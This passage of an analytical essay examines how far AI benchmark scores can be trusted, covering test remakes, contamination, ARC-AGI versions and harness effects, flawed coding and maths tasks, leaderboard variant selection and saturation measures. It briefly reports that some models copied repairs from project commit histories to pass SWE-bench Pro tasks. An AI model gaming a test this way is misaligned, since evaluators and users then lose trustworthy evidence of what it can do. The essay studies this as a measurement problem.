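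On the set intended to match the original most closely, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The highest-scoring models lost slightly less than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted models to the old photographs.

The size of the drop depended heavily on how the researchers chose the photographs:

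| New test set | Average share of workers who confirmed the label | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers confirmed each photograph | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Photographs with the most confirmations | 93% | +2.1 points |

On the middle set, with five guesses allowed per photograph, the eleven best models lost between 0.5 and 0.8 points, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

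In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced most of the large drop to the matching. Only a few workers had judged each photograph, so some photographs seemed clearer than they were, and matching on these noisy figures let harder photographs into the new test. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

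In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made a new version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems used to test language models. The new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model. To check that the two sets were equally hard, the researchers gave people 15 minutes on each. On average, people solved 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k.

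The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 percentage points, and a revised version reported drops of up to 8. In some model families, scores fell at almost every model size, while the scores of the leading models of the time hardly fell. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that memorisation explains part of the drop. Even the models with the largest drops could still solve many of the new problems.

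In both cases the old scores were somewhat too high but still a fair guide to which models were better at the task tested. Neither remake can show whether the models were good at anything else.

### Altered problems and later contests

Scores have often dropped more on altered tests than on remakes. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant remarks to GSM8K problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time.

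*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark in two ways. Accuracy hardly changed on the versions that kept the original method of solution, but on those that required a different method it fell by 16.5 percentage points for o1-mini and 12.9 for a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some models applied the old method where it no longer worked. The problems that required a different method were also harder, so not all of the drop reflects dependence on a familiar method.

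Annual competitions can serve as remakes because each year's problems are new. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on competitions soon after they took place. They found strong signs that models had seen the problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but the best models also did very well on new competitions in 2025. As with the earlier remakes, contamination raised some scores, but most of the ability was real.

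The same models did much worse at writing proofs. The best of them earned slightly less than 40% of the marks on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This weakness didn't last long, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem.

### Giving every model the same practice

A developer who never looks at the test questions can still train a model on thousands of similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They point out that it makes comparisons between models misleading, though they don't regard it as cheating.

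"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares more than 50 open models, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and about 17 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using multiple-choice questions before the MMLU test and worked mathematical solutions before the GSM8K test. Afterward, the difference between older and newer models was close to zero and no longer statistically significant.

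So essentially none of the newer models' lead remained at equal computation. Newer models that used more computation still scored higher.

On MMLU, much of the newer models' advantage seems to have come from the question format. Evaluators usually score HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by checking which answer text a model assigns the highest probability. With this scoring, the newer models had no significant lead at equal computation. When the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models pulled ahead. Their training had apparently included more practice at choosing a letter, which is a narrow skill.

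Practice for GSM8K taught models to solve school arithmetic problems, and results on GSM1k show that such learning can carry over to new problems. This ability is useful to anyone who needs arithmetic done, but it is weak evidence of general progress, because older models could acquire it with a modest amount of extra training. A 17-point lead gained this way gives little reason to expect a lead on tasks the developer didn't prepare for.

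The adjustment can also hide a real difference. Suppose one model learned arithmetic from ordinary text and another learned it only from drills. After both have done the same drills, they may score the same, even though the first might be better at some task that neither has practised. Researchers would have to test both on such a task as well to detect this.

The study covers models of up to about 70 billion parameters and predates most reasoning models. Repeating it on the leading closed models would require their developers' cooperation, since outsiders can't retrain them freely.

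### ARC-AGI, from version 1 to version 2

ARC-AGI is the longest-running attempt to test AI systems on unfamiliar problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The official test puzzles are hidden, so each test is a new version of the public puzzles.

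Progress was slow for years. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best contest score was 20% in 2020 and only 33% four years later, and that GPT-3 scored 0% when given the puzzles directly. It concludes that the generality of leading AI systems had been "roughly static". Scores on many other benchmarks rose in those years, so this conclusion depends on one family of puzzles measuring generality better than all those benchmarks.

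In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7% on version 1 of ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The test puzzles were hidden, so these scores could show that o3 had not just memorised answers. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so the hidden ones were not a new kind of puzzle for it.

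Version 2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but its puzzles require more steps, and their rules depend more on context. The results for models released that year, published by ARC Prize, were low. The released version of o3, which differs from the preview, scored 6.5% in its "high" setting, and Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6%. Later models closed most of the gap between the two versions:

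| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The first three rows come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark. The last two come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

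Vahdati and colleagues conclude that scores fall by a factor of two to three from version 1 to version 2 for every type of system, and that this indicates "fundamental limitations" in combining rules. But the factor varies in their own figures. It is 2.3 between the contest winners of 2024 (55.5%) and 2025 (24.0%), who built different systems, but 1.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released after the survey, it is 1.05. The early drop showed what those systems couldn't yet do, but it isn't evidence of a lasting limit.

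Version 2 is also harder for people. The survey cites an average score of 77% for individual workers on the public test puzzles of version 1 and 60% for individual test-takers on version 2. Its figure of 100% for human performance on every version describes what panels of people can solve together. The individual averages come from different studies, but they suggest that some of the drop in AI systems' scores reflects greater difficulty and not just unfamiliarity.

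A high score on these puzzles doesn't require a general system. Vahdati and colleagues describe one program with 7 million parameters that solved 45% of version 1, and another with 76,000 parameters that solved 20% to 34%. Language models have billions of parameters, and neither program can hold a conversation or write software. The winners of the 2025 contest trained their system on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on version 2. The best score on version 2 in the 2026 contest was 91.25%, according to Faisal's news report *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

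Large language models may also have learned a lot about this benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of new forms of contamination in which a model knows a kind of puzzle well without having seen the test items. When ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours, the model matched the digits to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning.

### Version 3 and its scoring

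ARC Prize released version 3 of its benchmark in March 2026. It replaces the earlier grid puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. This makes it a much better test of whether skill at the earlier puzzles transfers to a new kind of problem.

The scores are not comparable with those of versions 1 and 2. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

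score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

An AI system that needs 100 actions where the human reference is 10 scores 1%. The organisers also planned to stop systems at five times the human number of actions. Under that rule, any completed level earns at least 4%, so an average below 1% means a system completed very few levels.

Most of the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% probably came from levels that earlier models had not understood, because ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Moderate gains in efficiency can also raise the score a lot, since the score squares efficiency. A system that completes every level with 3.6 times the human number of actions scores about 8%, and one that needs 1.26 times as many scores 63%. In principle, GPT-6 Astra could therefore have made the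 same gain by playing the same levels with about a third as many actions.

An ordinary person would also score below 100%. At release, the human reference for that score was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's later report on Astra uses an easier standard, the median number of actions among people who completed the level. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

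The Decoder reported that the best score on version 3 at its release was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. Vahdati and colleagues give 13% for version 3 right after Opus 4.6's scores on the first two versions, but a different system, StochasticGoose, got that score in 2025 on a preview of six games. Opus 4.6's score fell far more from version 2 to version 3 than their survey suggests.

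ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by the two models, which both scored below 0.5% on the benchmark. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* recounts that in one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step that one control rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about key combinations as the arcade game *Breakout*.

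Scores then rose very quickly. The adapter in the table is the harness that also preserves a model's hidden reasoning.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.25% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
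| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures for the last three models come from Faisal's report, a secondary source. ARC Prize's list gives one figure per model without naming the harness. For Argon and GPT-6.2, that figure matches the adapter score Faisal reports, so the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score too.

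### What the harness contributes

According to OpenAI, Sol scored low because the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol still had its recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step.

Astra's results fit this explanation. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW points out that this is 34 points more than its score at maximum effort on the standard harness. On that harness, more effort usually raised Astra's score, from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. But with no reasoning effort it scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes that the standard harness keeps.

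The harness can change which model is ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score with the adapter, but Fable 5.2 leads it by 11 points with the standard harness. The adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish the leading models.

Some harnesses supply the solution rather than just a better memory. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness hand-designed for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that are available to all users and were not developed for the benchmark. By that standard, Astra's 99.9% is legitimate.

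### Transfer or preparation

On one reading, the rise on version 3 reflects a general ability that carried over to unfamiliar games. The test games were hidden, and Astra seemed to understand them. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used that to plan several moves ahead. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which a system trying moves at random until something worked could not have done.

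The result on hidden games is also harder to achieve than it may seem. ARC Prize reports that the developer of one prize-winning small system found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones. Hidden games could leak when closed models are tested, because ARC Prize has to send the games to a developer's servers, but nothing in the published results indicates that anyone misused them. In the 2026 contest, the team Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on version 3 with a system that can run offline.

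On the other reading, developers learned to handle a new family of problems after they saw it. The timing supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on version 1 and 68.8% on version 2 but failed almost completely on version 3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the new format became public. Anthropic has not explained the gain, but it could have trained Opus 5 on similar games without using any of the test games.

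Results from late 2026 show that skill at version 2 still doesn't guarantee skill at version 3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on version 1. On version 2, Inkling scores 81.7% and Sonnet scores 83.9%, but on version 3, Inkling scores 2.55% and Sonnet scores 72.44%. Part of this gap may come from different harnesses. But even if the adapter raised Sonnet's score by 48 points, as it did Argon's, Sonnet would still score about 24% without it. Sonnet has some advantage over Inkling that matters for the games but hardly matters for the grids. It could be practice with similar games or a broader ability to carry out long tasks.

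Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Witness, gives more direct evidence. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 trails it by 30 points on ARC-AGI-2. Opus 5 also improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of a particular genre.

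Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall (1.5%, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*). Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Both readings therefore seem partly right, since Opus 5's ability extended to games outside the benchmark but its ARC-AGI-3 score exaggerated the gain.

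There is less evidence of this kind for Astra and its successors. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a critic of claims that current AI is generally intelligent, calls the model impressive and says the key question is how robustly it can model unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. High efficiency isn't conclusive evidence of generalisation either, since a person who had practised on thousands of puzzle games would also need fewer moves than a beginner.

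The clearest evidence about transfer comes from models that were finished before a new family of problems became public. Those models did badly when ARC-AGI-3 was released, which fits Burnham's "contingent" world better than his "deep" one. But the standard harness caused part of that failure. ARC Prize also designs its benchmarks to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", which partly explains the low first scores.

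Systems now catch up much faster. It took about five years for a system to exceed 75% on version 1, but less than a year for one to reach 84.6% on version 2, and about six months for Astra to reach 62.7% on version 3 with the standard harness. This may be because models have become more general and need less preparation for each new family, but developers may also have put more effort into each version than into the one before.

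ARC Prize plans to release version 4 in early 2027, according to Faisal, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Scores from models completed before then will be better evidence about transfer than scores from models trained afterwards. It would also help to give Opus 4.6 and Astra the same training on a set of practice games and then test them on hidden ones. Any lead that Astra kept could not be due to more practice at such games.

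## Errors and selection in the published record

Without retests, judgements about past progress depend on published scores. Those scores can mislead when the problems are faulty, developers publish only some of their results, or testers run the systems under different conditions. Analysts can also introduce errors when they choose what to include.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of each bug and the code as it was before the original repair. The model's repair counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, many of which programmers wrote for the original repair.

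OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had engineers audit the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests require implementation details that a correct repair doesn't need. For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that aren't in the description.

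The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best reported score. Progress may have seemed to slow because the models were running out of problems that were possible to pass.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning contained information from the software's release notes about when the parameter was introduced. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem.

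Some problems can be passed only by remembering something, and these are unhelpful for judging generality. An item response model would make matters worse because few models pass these problems, so it would rate them as very difficult and give extra credit to the models that remember the most.

The audit is itself biased because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. It could not show how many of the other 362 problems have tests so lax that wrong repairs pass. If analysts remove only the faults it found, scores rise, but any undeserved passes remain.

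### How a score can exceed the ceiling

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks are broken.

If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score more than 70%, or about 512 tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones.

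OpenAI's definition of "broken" explains part of this. It covers four faults:

- The tests are too strict about how the model writes its code.
- The prompt omits requirements that the tests enforce.
- The prompt points the model towards the wrong behaviour.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

Only the first three faults make a task harder to pass. The human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's software agents did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the share of broken tasks falls from 34.1% to 24.7% for the human reviewers and from 27.4% to 23.3% for the agents. The ceiling would then be about 75% based on the human reviews or 77% based on the agents' reviews, still below 80.3%.

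So models apparently passed some tasks despite overly strict tests or inadequate prompts. They may have guessed what the original programmers wanted, remembered the repair, or looked it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record changes to the code.

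The 30% figure is also uncertain. Both of OpenAI's reviews looked closely only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. An independent audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. By that estimate, 76% to 85% of the tasks are solvable, so a model could score 80.3% without passing any unsolvable ones.

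### Mistaking an error for a limit

FrontierMath's problems are original and mostly unpublished, but they contained many errors too. Epoch AI first estimated from a random sample that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. It later reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems. To be cautious, it allowed for errors in 10%, and it concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

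In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

The earlier analysis allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and treated the remaining unsolved ones as beyond the models' abilities. Since 42% of the problems contained errors, those errors could explain all of the remaining failures. This isn't certain, because some of the errors may have been in problems that models had already solved, but the conclusion about the models' limits no longer has much support.

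Faulty problems can also make one field seem to lag behind others. Suppose 30% of the tasks in a coding benchmark are impossible to pass, and two models score 35% and 65%. The models are 0.41 units apart on the curve that Ho and colleagues use for their joined scale, with a slope of 3. But they solved 50% and 93% of the passable tasks, which would put them 0.85 units apart. If the other benchmarks are sound and the second model improved on the first equally in every field, it will appear to have improved about half as much in coding as in the other fields.

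The obvious remedy is to correct the faulty problems and score the systems again. If only the answer key or the tests were wrong, anyone with the systems' original answers can rescore them. If the wording of a problem has changed, someone has to run the systems again, which is often impossible for old ones. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists both the old and the corrected FrontierMath among the 59 benchmarks in its index. This keeps the scores of models that nobody has rerun, but it also keeps the old errors and counts many problems twice.

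### Publishing the best of several attempts

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, sees anonymous answers from two models and picks the better answer. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is related to the item response curve and bases the chance of winning on the difference between the two language models' strengths.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million votes and found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

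This inflates scores even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten such variants, and their scores differ only because of normally distributed measurement noise. Each has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above its true strength. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. So about half the time, the highest of the ten scores is at least 1.5 standard deviations too high. On average, it is 1.54 standard deviations too high.

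Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals were roughly ±20 points, so one standard deviation was about 10 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess if one standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
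| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The paper claims a larger effect from its simulation but gives two different figures, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the noise between the identical copies.

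LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, raised a similar objection. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that Singh and colleagues chose the simulation's variance arbitrarily. By LMArena's calculation, testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the excess disappears as new votes come in. The response also says that any developer may test several variants, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

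LMArena is right that new votes remove the excess due to noise. But if the variants really differ, the developer can also pick the one that best suits Arena voters, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues tested two different versions of a larger Aya Vision model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

They also trained three copies of a small model, replacing part of the usual training data with Arena conversations in two of them. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, the copy trained with 70% Arena data had a win rate of 49.9% against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 23.5% for the copy trained without Arena data. Their MMLU scores were 65.9% and 66.5%, respectively. LMArena objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what would happen in the Arena itself. The result is still a clear example of a large gain on one kind of test that didn't carry over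 to another.

LMArena (2025) now marks a model's score as preliminary if it is based on votes cast before the model's release, and removes the label once enough new votes have accumulated. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every variant's score permanently. Only their proposal would let an analyst see how many attempts came before the one a developer chose to publish.

### Why blanks are not random

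Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose a model's true scores on ten benchmarks average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and its developer publishes the best five. The published scores will average about 67 and the withheld ones about 53. An analyst who fills each gap with the model's published average will overestimate the withheld scores by about 15 points on average. Because the filled-in scores are identical, the analyst will also underestimate how much the model's performance varies between benchmarks.

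Statisticians call scores "missing at random" if, after accounting for the recorded data, a score's chance of being missing doesn't depend on the score itself. The usual ways of filling gaps, such as averaging over similar models, as Burnham did, or predicting scores from a curve, assume this. The assumption fails in the example above because scores are missing there because they are low.

Analysts often test a method for filling in missing scores by hiding some known scores and predicting them. This can make the method look more accurate than it is, because people chose which scores to publish, and the missing ones may be lower. A better check is to lower the filled-in scores gradually and report how far they must fall before the conclusion changes. A finding of broad progress is weak if it disappears when the missing scores are set five points below their predicted values.

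Third-party evaluations would fill some of the gaps, but few exist. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, and finds that only eight include a third-party evaluation.

Scores also go missing when leaderboards stop testing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped receiving votes, although the organisers' public code listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 88% to 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. The share of prompts in English also fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, so a retired model's score largely reflects a different mix of tasks from a current model's.

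To test whether retiring models affects a leaderboard's rankings, Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common over time. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final order of the remaining models. LMArena now publishes a list of retired models, which analysts can use to identify out-of-date scores but not to work out what the current ones would be.

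### One table, many test conditions

A table with no gaps can still combine scores that aren't comparable. Of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed*, 22 took some or all of their scores for competing models from other reports, and only eight gave results from rerunning those models under a single set of conditions.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) documents the source of every copied score in its results table and shows how much such sources can differ. GPT-OSS-120B scores 58.29 on the Multi-Challenge benchmark in NVIDIA's report and 45.34 on the benchmark's own leaderboard.

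Small changes in test settings can change a model's score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the prompt and sampling settings. *Rollout Cards* (2026) catalogues 22 such discrepancies, including a 24.6-point gap between prompt templates run with the same harness.

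Benchmark scores also depend on the computing budget. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a comment noting that the announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's run of o3-mini gave 11%. The higher scores may have come from extra computation, tools or repeated attempts, which ordinary users could not reproduce.

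Several studies have measured how much the harness affects results when everything else is the same. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which introduces a corrected set of 642 tasks, ran three open-weight models with three harnesses on every task. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses only 0.3%. However, the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with the Pi harness than with the other two.

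Other comparisons give similar results. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, average harness effects ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares many benchmarks and finds that the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

These small averages seem hard to reconcile with some gaps reported elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences of nearly 48 points for a single model on a smaller version of that benchmark.

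This is partly because the large figures are extremes. Some also come from very small samples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test varied by 0.267 depending on the harness, but each harness ran only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks. Chance alone changed one of the scores by two tasks.

Averages can also hide important effects, because a harness that helps one model and hurts another has an average effect near zero. In published tables, developers tend to use harnesses that suit their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, its developer's own harness. If a table uses the higher score for coding and ordinary test conditions for everything else, Opus 4.5 will look more specialised in coding than it is.

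*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a harness can change which tasks a system solves without raising its total score, which also complicates judgements of breadth. An analyst looking for neglected subfamilies could mistake a weakness caused by the harness for a weakness of the model. The paper recommends testing each model with several harnesses if the question is about the model itself.

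The simplest remedy is to run every model the same way, as described in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This makes scores comparable, but a shared harness can still suit one model better than another, as Pi did with Inkling.

For existing tables, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an automatic warning when two reported scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5% of the scale. The rule would flag GPT-OSS-120B's two scores on Multi-Challenge, but not the three scores, ranging from 89.48 to 92.92, that *Rufus-Air* lists for Qwen3.5-122B on a mathematics competition. A gap of that size can easily decide which of two leading models is ahead. The rule also can't detect anything when only one score exists.

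A statistical correction for the harness has a similar limitation, because it works only if several models have been tested with each harness. If every developer has tested only its own model with its own harness, no calculation can separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's.

### What counts as saturated

Analysts also choose which benchmarks, dates, models and cut-offs to use, often after seeing the results. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices can affect a count. It classified 60 text-based benchmarks by how well each still separates the leading models, and found that 29 were highly or very highly saturated.

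They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers, along with others from highly cited papers. They kept those with clear scoring rules and recent leaderboards, and required benchmarks from the developers' reports to appear in at least five reports. They added others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests. The rules are reasonable, but they favour popular benchmarks, so "nearly half" is not an estimate for all benchmarks.

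Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and saturation = e^(−R²)

The standard error, SE, depends on the number of test questions, n:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α)

If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for two independent percentages. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, because otherwise a few huge benchmarks would seem to separate models almost perfectly. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 87%:

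| α | Effective number of questions | Saturation index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.996 | very high |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.64 | moderate |
| 1 | 10,000 | practically 0 | very low |

The same scores can therefore put a benchmark in the highest category or the lowest. On the study's real data, changing α from 0.5 to 1 left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less (rank correlation 0.92), so the study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

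The index also doesn't depend on whether scores are close to the maximum. Five models that all score 20% would count as saturating a benchmark, though Akhtar and colleagues say this is better described as stagnation. Their finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated follows partly from the formula, since more questions reduce both the standard error and the index.

### What retiring old tests does to the sample

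Using these categories to keep only unsaturated benchmarks would remove 29 of the 60, and the rest would not be a random sample. Expert-written benchmarks tended to be less saturated than others of similar age.

New benchmarks also differ in kind from the ones they replace. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that text-only tests with short, easily graded tasks that experts can do are now obsolete. Useful replacements need images, long tasks, answers that are hard to grade, or problems beyond human experts.

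The invented scores below show how this can change the apparent pace of progress.

| | Average of three old text tests | Average of three new tests with long tasks | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| This year's model | 96 | 50 | 73 |
| Gain | 6 | 30 | 18 |

An analyst who drops the old tests reports a gain of 30 points instead of 18. The remaining three tests also can't show whether the model improved at anything besides long tasks. If next year's model falls back to 86 on the old tests because its developer neglected those skills, nobody will notice.

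Keeping the old tests is only a partial solution, because scores close to the maximum can hardly rise. Analysts who want to judge breadth can report old and new tests separately and occasionally run new models on the old ones to check for lost abilities. That costs money and produces mostly unsurprising results, so few people do it.

### Rules in advance, later results and individual answers

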